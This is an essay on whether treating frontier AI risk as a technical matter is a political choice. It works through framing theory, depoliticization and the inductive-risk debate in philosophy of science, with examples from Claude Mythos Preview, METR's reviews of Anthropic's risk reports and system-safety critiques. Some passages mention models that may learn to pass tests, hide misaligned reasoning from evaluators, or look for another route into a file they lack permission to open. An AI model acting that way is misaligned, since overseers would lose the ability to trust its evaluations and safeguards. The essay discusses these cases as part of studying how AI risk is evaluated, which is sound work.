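# Is framing AI risk as technical a political choice?

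## What do "technical", "political" and "framing" mean in this dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when people misuse it, when it malfunctions, or when it shifts money or power from one group to another. Governments, companies and scientists often describe the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as technical problems. In this view, experts can measure how dangerous a model is by testing it, and engineers can then make it less dangerous. This appeals to states that distrust each other, because they can compare test results without first agreeing about democracy or trade. Critics answer that calling the risks technical settles without debate questions that should be open to argument, such as which harms count, who is an expert and who bears the burden.

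Some of the dispute comes from people on both sides using "technical" and "political" loosely. A single case helps to distinguish the two terms.

### One model, three descriptions

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

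One way to describe the risk is as a capability to measure, as the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does. The institute, a British government body, gave the model hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks, and found a significant improvement on the simulations. A later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's "cyber ranges", mock networks for practicing attacks. When the risk is described this way, the experts are the people who build and run tests, and the remedies are better tests, safeguards inside the model and advice to businesses.

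Much in this description is open to dispute, but more data can settle such disputes or at least narrow them. The AI Security Institute calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports the skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier with David Lie, criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing how often the model raised false alarms. In May Anthropic supplied part of that information, reporting that 90.6% of the 1,752 supposedly serious flaws that reviewers had checked were real.

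The same risk can also be framed as a question of who may hold the capability. Schneier on Security objected that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems got protection first. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, because without it European banks could not realistically test their defenses against an attacker who had the model. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, who concluded that Europe cannot depend on private firms or foreign decisions to protect itself. By June Anthropic was widening access to about 200 organizations, with the new ones across 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Under this framing, the relevant experts include diplomats,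 lawyers and bank supervisors, and the remedies are access agreements, licensing or a European model. Even a perfect measurement of Mythos would not settle whether an American company should choose which hospitals get protection first.

The risk can also be framed as a question of who pays. By October, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Much of the affected software is open source, so anyone may use and change the code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Someone has to do that checking, and someone else then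 has to write the repair. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that sign up. *The Rich Have Cyber Bodyguards* (Blakeley, 2026), an opinion piece about much more than one model, complains bluntly that governments and corporations spend billions defending themselves while scammers with AI tools defraud pensioners. On this framing, maintainers, insurers and consumer groups know things that testers don't, and the remedies are public money, free tools and legal liability for software makers.

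A person could accept all three descriptions without contradiction, but they still compete for limited meeting time and money.

### Framing

The standard term for the difference between the three descriptions is framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as choosing "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. A test score for Mythos, presented alone, defines a problem and perhaps hints at a remedy, but leaves the moral judgment unstated.

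Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, and 72% chose A. The experimenters then described the same programs by how many people would die. Under Program A, 400 people would die for certain. Under Program B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose Program A when it was described this way.

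Both wordings are true and include every number, so a technical description can be accurate and still influence what people decide. But framing may have less influence outside the experiment, whose subjects saw one frame and had little else to go on. A parliament debating Mythos also hears from banks, intelligence agencies and newspapers. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text doesn't guarantee that it influenced readers.

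*Technical framing* means presenting an AI risk as a matter that experts can settle by measurement, testing and engineering. The term describes how people present a risk and whom they expect to settle it, not what kind of risk it is. For example, repairing open-source software involves a lot of engineering, and someone could frame its cost technically too, as a shortage of good automatic repair tools.

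### Four things that "political" can mean

A critic who calls the technical framing of AI risk political may be making any of four claims. Each can be true while the other three are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The *effects claim* is that the frame helps some people more than others. Suppose a tester reports, correctly, that a model finds flaws mainly in web browsers and popular open-source programs. Schneier on Security expects roughly this pattern, because language models do best on material that resembles their training data. Defenders who work from the report will protect browsers well and the software in medical devices badly. This can happen even if the tester has no stake in the outcome, the report only counts flaws, and medical devices are discussed at length elsewhere. To establish the effects claim, a critic has to compare who gains and loses under this frame with who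 would gain and lose under a realistic alternative, since nearly every policy has some losers.

The *content claim* is that the supposedly technical statement contains a value judgment, a view about what matters or how much, which evidence alone cannot settle. Suppose a climbing club declares a type of rope unsafe because it fails once in 10,000 falls. The failure rate is a measurement, but "unsafe" adds a view about how much danger is acceptable for a day's climbing. The other three claims fail in this example, because all the members use the same ropes, they debated the matter openly, and none of them sells rope. The Mythos figures contain a similar step. Reviewers found that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real, and that 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Whether a flaw exists is close to a matter of fact, but calling it critical involves ranking possible harms.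 Proving a content claim means finding the step where two people who accept all the same data could still disagree, and showing that the conclusion depends on it. Philosophers of science have a well-known argument of this type about inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis when the two errors have different consequences.

Some critics worry more that the frame keeps certain issues from being discussed at all. This is the *agenda claim*. Entman gives the example of American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people heard the case for it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. An agenda can also be narrow for innocent reasons and do no harm. A one-day workshop on testing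 methods will not have time to discuss who pays for repairs, and perhaps nobody is worse off if a parliament discusses it the next day. Evidence for an agenda claim comes from invitation lists, minutes and what happened to proposals that somebody did make. It is hard to collect because an issue that nobody raised leaves no record. The critic also has to show that the frame kept the issue out, rather than a shortage of time or interest.

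The last claim is the *motive claim*, that somebody chose the frame because it served an interest. Carrigan (2016), in *Institutionalised depoliticisation at the IMF*, quotes a passage by the sociologist Linsey McGoey about the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. McGoey writes that political objectives often drive the Fund's economic decisions, and that the Fund then presents those decisions as purely technical policies for growth. She relies on the testimony of Jacques Polak, a former director of research at the Fund. Insider testimony is the right kind of evidence for a claim about motives, as are private documents or a pattern of someone dropping the frame as soon as it stops serving their interests. Showing that someone benefited from the frame proves little, because people also benefit from things they did not plan. Bad motives can also have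 no effect. A company might talk up its test scores in the hope of avoiding regulation, but publish accurate scores and be regulated anyway after a full debate.

These claims are easy to confuse. A critic shows that a frame has unequal effects and lets the audience infer that people conspired to produce them. An offended scientist replies that nobody conspired, which is true but doesn't change the effects.

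### Depoliticization

Framing is how people describe a risk. Depoliticization changes who decides what to do about it, or who appears to decide, by moving the decision out of open political dispute, for instance by handing it to experts or rules. Political scientists developed the idea mostly by studying economic policy. They most often quote Peter Burnham's 2001 definition, which describes a form of statecraft that consists in "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making".

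The classic case is the independent central bank. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s, when economists argued that politicians would always be tempted to stimulate the economy before an election and leave the inflation until afterwards. Firms and workers would expect this, so they would not believe even a sincere promise of low inflation. A bank that politicians could not control would be more believable. During the 1990s most capitalist states gave their central banks independence on this reasoning. This also spared ministers the blame for each rise in interest rates.

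Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, brought order to a concept that others had used for many different things. They distinguish between principles, tactics and tools. The principle is the general belief that some kinds of decision are better kept away from elected politicians. A tactic is a way of acting on that belief. Tools are the particular bodies, rules or arguments that carry a tactic out, so that the Bank of England, for example, is a tool. The distinction is useful because people can share the principle and quarrel over the tactic, or accept the tactic and think this particular body hopeless. There are three tactics:

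- **Institutional.** Politicians set broad goals and leave the daily decisions to a body at arm's length, as with the central bank. The nearest AI example is a government testing body such as the AI Security Institute, though the fit is loose. The institute sits inside a government department, and it reports on models without having the power to forbid them.
- **Rule-based.** Politicians bind themselves to a rule and then present a decision as the rule's result. Britain's Labour government did this from 1997 with its "golden rule" on public borrowing. In AI the counterpart is a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk at which an action, such as releasing a model, is ruled out. Once the threshold exists, a refusal to release can look like arithmetic, though somebody had to choose the number.
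- **Preference-shaping.** Politicians persuade the public that an issue lies beyond political control. In the 1990s many governments said that globalization left them no choice about economic policy. SecurityBrief Asia quotes a possible AI example from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said of Mythos that it was "not a special model", that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that the world would have to get ready.

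Clark's remark also shows why the label has to be used with care, since a statement can close off a political question and still be true. The remark moves attention from whether anyone should build such systems to how everyone should prepare for them, but it was also a pretty good forecast, given how GPT-5.5 was scoring by June.

Clark is not a minister, either, and the early research on depoliticization was almost entirely about ministers. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, published in *Policy & Politics*, argues that this focus was too narrow and that people outside the state also depoliticize issues. Without that broader view, the concept would hardly apply to AI, where companies write many of the thresholds and scientists write many of the reports.

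Flinders and Buller call depoliticization "arena-shifting" because it moves the political argument to a place with fewer people rather than ending it. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, suggests that state managers who step back in this way may end up with more control, because opponents have nobody obvious to blame. The shift can also fail. British politicians have broken or rewritten their own fiscal rules many times, as Wamsley notes, and each time the rule itself becomes a subject of dispute.

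The political scientist Colin Hay offers a way to track such movements. Leighton, in *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, quotes his definition of politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice". A matter isn't political in this sense if fate settles it or if it concerns only one person. Hay sorts issues into four realms, which are, from bottom to top, necessity, where people think nothing can be done, the private sphere of individual choice, the public sphere of open discussion, and the governmental sphere of law and state action. An issue becomes more political as it moves up and less political as it moves down. The smacking of children moved up when governments took up what had been a family matter. Environmental damage moves down when officials treat it as a matter of what shoppers buy.

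Software flaws fit the scheme well. A person who says that hackers will always get in places these flaws in the realm of necessity. Telling people to update their phones makes the matter private, a newspaper campaign about hospital security makes it public, and Gozi's demand for European access makes it governmental. The measurements of Mythos seem to have moved the issue toward the governmental realm. European lawmakers were angry because they had heard how capable the model was. So a technical frame need not depoliticize an issue, and whether it did in a given case is an empirical question.

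*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* objects that Hay's ladder is too linear and strips issues of their ideological setting, so it can show that an issue has moved down without explaining why anyone moved it. That seems a fair criticism of Hay's theory, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which way an issue has moved.

### The thesis in its strongest form

With these distinctions in hand, the critics' case can take a form that is hard to dismiss:

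1. Any description of an AI risk picks out some features of the situation and leaves out others, and the evidence alone does not dictate the selection.
2. Technical findings about AI risk, especially the ones people act on, rest partly on value judgments about which informed people can reasonably differ.
3. By presenting a risk as technical, institutions hand those judgments to the people who can measure and test frontier models, and make them harder for everyone else to see and contest.
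4. As a result some harms and remedies get less attention than they would under another workable description, and the losses fall mainly on people and countries with little say.
5. The governments, companies and scientists who use the technical frame could use a different one, or add to it, and they can foresee these effects.
6. Therefore framing AI risk as technical is a political choice, and those who make it owe the others a justification.

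The motive claim is left out on purpose, because the argument works just as well if everyone involved means well. A critic who adds an accusation of bad faith has to prove it, which is hard and doesn't strengthen the conclusion. Premise 1 is nearly a truism and supports little by itself, since it is equally true of bus timetables. Premise 2 is the content claim. Premises 3 and 4 bring in depoliticization, the agenda claim and the effects claim. They are largely empirical, so they might hold for one institution and fail for another. The conclusion leaves open whether the political choice is a good one, as many people think central bank independence was.

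Premise 5 is hardest to defend when rival states meet. If American and Chinese officials met to discuss a model like Mythos, both sides could bring engineers to compare testing methods. But once someone asked who may hold the model, the discussion would turn to export controls and espionage, and one delegation may well go home, or never come. The two governments might meet only on the understanding that the talks will stay technical. Other countries have to live with the result. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers, states with some influence but much less than a superpower, as anxious about what the new models mean for their security. A government that has no such model and cannot easily afford the repairs may most need answers to the questions the rivals would leave out to keep talking.

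## Do technical findings about AI risk depend on value judgments?

Premise 2 of the critics' case is that technical findings about AI risk rest partly on value judgments. Philosophers were debating whether this is true of scientific findings in general before anyone coined the term "artificial intelligence", and they developed most of the arguments using examples about drugs, vaccines and rat livers.

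### Rudner's argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953, in a short paper called *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
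4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is, typically, an ethical question.
6. Therefore scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We would want to be extremely confident before accepting that the drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept that a batch of machine-stamped buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. The statistics work the same way in both cases, and only the consequences of being wrong differ.

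Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment when they decide the evidence is strong enough to accept a conclusion. He was not accusing them of bending the data toward what they want to be true. A chemist who badly wants a drug to be safe still gets the same reading from the instrument, but the decision to stop checking and write "safe" involves a value judgment. An evaluator who writes that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon has made the same kind of decision.

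### Jeffrey's reply

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has, say, a 97% probability and let whoever has to act decide whether that is high enough. Jeffrey also thought that scientists who tried to accept or reject hypotheses would fail, because people use the same finding to make many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single level of confidence suits both uses. Likewise, a company deciding whether to release a model and a bank planning its security repairs may both rely on an estimate of how well the model can hack, but they face quite different losses if the estimate is wrong.

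Engineers developed a similar division of labor. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis, thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk, and that society then decides how much to tolerate. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

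Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. That doesn't seem to follow, since a person can be 97% confident of rain without holding any further theory about their own confidence. Later critics of Jeffrey focused instead on how scientists arrive at the probability.

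### Douglas on the choices that come earlier

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, a 2000 paper by Heather Douglas, examines this question through research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In a 1978 study, researchers fed dioxin to rats and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Other pathologists looked at the same slides in 1980 and again in 1990, and each group arrived at different counts because some of the slides were borderline. Pathologists have to classify these slides before anyone can calculate a probability from the data. A tendency to call them cancerous makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while a tendency to call them benign makes it more likely that they will permit a harmful one.

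Evaluators of AI models have to judge borderline cases. Suppose a model lacks permission to open a file and looks for another way in. One reader of the transcript may call this an attempt to get around a safeguard, while another sees clumsy persistence. Someone has to choose a label, and the failure rate in the final report depends on hundreds of such labels.

Douglas's 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* distinguishes two roles that values can play. A value plays a *direct* role when it serves as a reason to believe something, as when a pathologist calls a slide benign because the client sells dioxin. Douglas considers this illegitimate when scientists are weighing evidence. A value plays an *indirect* role when it affects how much evidence a person demands, which she considers legitimate and often unavoidable. Value judgments in a risk report are therefore not enough to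 show bias, since they may have affected only how much evidence the evaluators demanded.

### Betz's defense of value-free science

Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) replies to this argument that scientists can hedge their claims. If pathologists disagree about the borderline slides, they can report a range of tumor counts. If the result depends on a disputed model of how harm rises with dose, they can say "if this model is right, then...". Scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and then assert it without weighing what would happen if it were false, much as people assert that Rome is in Italy without consulting their values.

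Hedging works better than Betz's opponents sometimes allow, but it can make a finding less useful. The claim "The chance that this model contributes to a catastrophe next year is between zero and 30%" may well be beyond reasonable doubt, but a minister could do almost nothing with it. Someone has to decide when the range is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. Evaluators also can't report every alternative. A test with only ten two-way design choices has 1,024 versions, of which they will report two or three.

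Jeffrey and Betz therefore answer much of Rudner's argument. A careful evaluator can leave the largest value judgment, how much risk is acceptable, to decision-makers, and can handle many of the smaller ones by reporting a range of results. Rudner is still right about something narrower than his conclusion, because any report short enough to use will contain some choices whose merits depend on which mistake would be worse. An evaluator who concludes "safe" or "low risk" has also judged how much risk is acceptable. But if a model passes under every sensible way of counting, these choices don't change the result, and the critic's point matters only to philosophy.

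### Where a threshold comes from

A simple calculation shows how much the losses from a wrong decision can matter. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model that is either dangerous or safe, and the probability that it is dangerous is p. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss D. Withholding a safe one causes a loss B, which includes missed medical uses and revenue.

Releasing the model carries an expected loss of p × D, and withholding it carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. Releasing is better when the first product is smaller:

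p × D < (1 − p) × B

Solving for p gives the risk threshold:

p < B / (B + D)

Suppose two officials read the same evaluation and accept its estimate that p is 5%. The official in the first row of the table thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, while the one in the second row thinks it would be nine times as bad.

| Losses | Threshold | Expected loss from releasing at 5% | Expected loss from withholding at 5% | Decision |
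|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1, D = 99 | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Withhold |
| B = 10, D = 90 | 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | Release |

The officials agree about the model but disagree about how bad a disaster is compared with a delay. More testing will therefore end their disagreement only if it moves the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

D also depends on further value judgments, because somebody has to decide how to add up different kinds of harm. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's example that, under what he called an individual value system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Starr also proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He at least gave a reason for this limit, though one can dispute it: people already accept roughly that much risk in everyday life.

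The threshold also depends on whose losses count. In the second row, if the company bore all of the loss from withholding the model but only a tenth of the loss from a disaster, because most victims could never get compensation from it, its private threshold would be 10 / (10 + 9), or about 53%. Its managers could be honest and good at estimating probabilities and still release a model that is more likely dangerous than safe. This is an extreme case, because real managers also have reputations and consciences, but it shows why outsiders care who sets the threshold.

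The formula is crude. It allows only two options, but Anthropic chose something in between when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations. It also treats all losses as interchangeable, and some people will refuse to weigh human extinction against any amount of lost revenue, which is also a value judgment.

### The estimate rests on choices too

So far both officials have accepted the 5%. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of cases of a certain kind. This failure rate differs from the probability that the model is dangerous, but a company can set a limit on either. Testers run 60 independent trials and see no failures.

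A model that has no failures in 60 trials may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of 60 clean trials is (1 − f)^60. Suppose the model passes if testers can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. At 95% confidence, they rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, which means any rate above about 4.9%, so the model passes. At 99% confidence, they rule out only rates that would produce a clean run less than 1% of the time, which means rates above about 7.4%. The model then fails on the same results, and would need 90 clean trials to pass.

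Scientists use a 95% confidence level mostly out of habit. If a model's failure rate is right at the allowed limit, they will wrongly clear it one time in 20 at 95% confidence and one time in 100 at 99%. Which level is right depends on what a wrongly cleared model might do. A 95% level seems more than enough for a customer service bot that occasionally invents a refund policy, but even 99% seems too low for a model with access to a power grid.

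Jeffrey's followers can reasonably reply that testers should report "60 trials, no failures" and let readers apply their own standard. But Douglas's problem arises again when testers count the failures. If one of the 60 transcripts is borderline and a strict reader marks it as a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%, so that one label determines whether the model meets the limit.

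Testers also decide how hard to push the model before they count anything. A team that gives it ten minutes and no tools will find less than a team that gives it a week, specialized software and extra training on the task. Too little effort produces false reassurance, while too much may reveal abilities that no real attacker could draw out. The right amount depends partly on the factual question of what attackers can do and partly on which mistake the testers would rather make.

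The baseline matters just as much. A tester can compare a person who uses the model with a person who has only a search engine, or with a person who uses a rival's model. The second comparison often makes the added risk look tiny, and every developer can use it to excuse itself by pointing to the others. Khlaaf and Myers West reject another baseline, average human performance, for military and other safety-critical uses, because AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and harder to predict.

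Someone also has to decide when to stop testing. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has only about a 4.6% chance of getting through a batch of 60 trials without a failure. If the developer makes a cosmetic change after each bad batch and tries again, the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is about 38%. A developer who reports only the last batch will look careful. Retraining between batches makes the results harder to interpret, because the model may learn to pass the test. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is already hard to rule out for the tests companies use to check whether models have the aims their developers intended.

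Not all of these choices are value judgments. Whether 60 trials are independent or are six scenarios repeated with the names changed is a question of fact. Some choices depend on the budget. A choice involves values when the case for it depends on which error would do more harm. A critic has to show this for each choice separately.

### Two evaluators, one body of evidence

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. The reviews are useful here because they record where two competent groups differed after examining much the same material.

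*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning. This disagreement was mostly about facts. If someone deliberately trained a model to reason in misaligned ways and the tests caught it, METR would have a reason to worry less, whatever level of risk it considers acceptable.

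Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more elaborate. It assesses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, through numbered claims with verdicts in words, such as "very unlikely" for one outcome and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" for another. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is Rudner's third premise. Anthropic also raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

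*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the power to veto or redact the review but did not use it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

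This contains two separate disagreements, though it can be read as agreement with minor complaints. One is about why the risk was low, a factual question with large consequences. Safeguards that keep a model harmless may also keep its successor harmless, but a model that is harmless only because it is weak gives no reassurance about more capable ones.

The other disagreement is about how much assurance is enough. Anthropic's main claim, that the risk is low, can be supported without confidently ruling out misalignment. METR held the report to that more demanding standard. Which standard a company should have to meet depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard the extra proof would be to get, so this disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on every probability. The two disagreements are hard to separate when verdicts are given in words rather than numbers. Two people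 who both say "low" may mean one in 50 and one in 5,000, and a reader cannot compare either verdict with a threshold.

### A factor of two

METR and Anthropic have also argued about a different danger, that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic's February 2026 report judged the risk of catastrophe from this to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with its conclusion, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded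 it. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version of METR's review, still finds the report's support for its conclusion inadequate.

Most of that dispute is about facts and method, and reading deep ethical content into it would be a stretch. A blank answer is not a "no," whatever one's values. METR made the ordinary complaint that a weak survey provides little evidence.

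In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the statement gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The two organizations disagreed about how to summarize 1.97 honestly, though neither had the arithmetic wrong.

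METR then made its own estimate with much more access, and Brinsa's account of it is a good example of what Betz recommends. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the baseline, since Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison.

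METR could hedge like this because it only had to describe the speed, but a company with a threshold has to say whether its models have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company in that position can act as though its models have crossed the threshold and risk a false alarm, or wait for better evidence and risk responding too late. The data don't determine which is better. The purpose of an early warning does seem to favor METR's caution, since people who install warning systems, such as smoke detectors, accept some false alarms.

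Jeffrey's division of labor also assumes that the people who decide can see what the scientists saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors speed up. That may be a good reason, but it too is a judgment about which harm is worse, and the redactions left the public little means of checking METR's conclusions. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so outsiders can reach their own verdicts. She expects that outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from speed than company staff do, would help the industry arrive at very different tradeoffs between speed and the risk of catastrophe. Other ways of bringing such judgments into the open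 all require someone outside the company who can see the evidence.

### Who draws the line

Khlaaf and Myers West think the AI industry has wrongly taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. They say that even during the Cold War, American society set its risk tolerances and thresholds for nuclear power through elected representatives, regulators and experts. AI companies, they argue, now set their own and use a race with China as the excuse.

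Their history is somewhat idealized. Starr was an engineer who proposed a number himself, so the boundary between advising and deciding was never perfectly clear. They also write that technologists are "exclusively" seeking to set the tolerances, which overlooks some legislation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An elected legislature made that value judgment in public. But the law leaves developers to define the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so the complaint is fair on that point.

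Those thresholds also change. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may revise a threshold because it has learned to measure something better or because the old threshold had become burdensome, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint about a larger change from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that a model is safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued more generally that a company at the frontier has far more power to raise safety standards across the industry than one that has fallen behind.

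In the formula, Amodei's general argument makes B larger, because a company that stops loses influence as well as sales. People who reason this way often make D smaller too, arguing that a less careful rival would release something similar anyway. Both changes raise the threshold. Each depends partly on facts, such as how far rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, so evidence could count against it. But METR could not measure how much extra danger the public should bear so that one company can keep its influence, even if nothing were redacted.

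## Which harms does a technical account of AI safety leave out?

METR and Anthropic were studying the same dangers, though they disagreed about how to measure them and how much proof to demand. Neither was studying wrongful arrests or electricity bills. Critics who object to this are making the agenda claim. Better measurement can't resolve their objection, because the choice of subject can favor some people over others even if every finding is sound.

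The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected early to AI safety's mostly technical agenda, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that this agenda was inadequate for advising governments, which were then turning to the young field for help as Britain prepared the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which assumes that a technology's safety depends on both its design and the organizations, workers, habits and power relations around it. They also complained that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

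An editorial can't demonstrate much in a page. The fuller version of the argument came from an engineer.

### Safety as a property of systems

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) in reply to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the most official account of AI safety then available. He published it about a week after the report, which 96 experts had produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after the Bletchley summit.

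Dobbe works in system safety, a discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and institutions. He takes most of his ideas from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines the discipline as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them. Analysts start with what must not happen where people will use the machine, then work down to what this requires of the software, the operator, the written procedures and the managers. The software's requirements come last, and nobody can write them without knowing the rest.

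Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft drug doses. The model gets one dose in 1,000 dangerously wrong, and the pharmacists who check its work catch 95% of these errors, so one dose in 20,000 reaches a patient with a dangerous error. The hospital then buys a better model, which errs once in 2,000 doses. The pharmacists come to trust it, management cuts their number, and they now catch only half of the errors, so one dose in 4,000 reaches a patient with a dangerous error. Patients now receive dangerous doses five times as often, but a test of the model alone would show only that its error rate had halved.

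Dobbe's central complaint is that the field confuses safety with reliability, though only reliability can be a property of a single component. He argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help someone persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements and train for surprises. The weather example is hard to answer, but the facial recognition example is weaker than it looks, because the 2025 report's definition of safety already covers use "for nefarious purposes".

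Dobbe finds the same confusion in the report's glossary. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with parts such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. He thinks such a boundary hides remedies as well as harms, because nobody looks outside the system they have defined for fixes such as training requirements, work protocols and bans.

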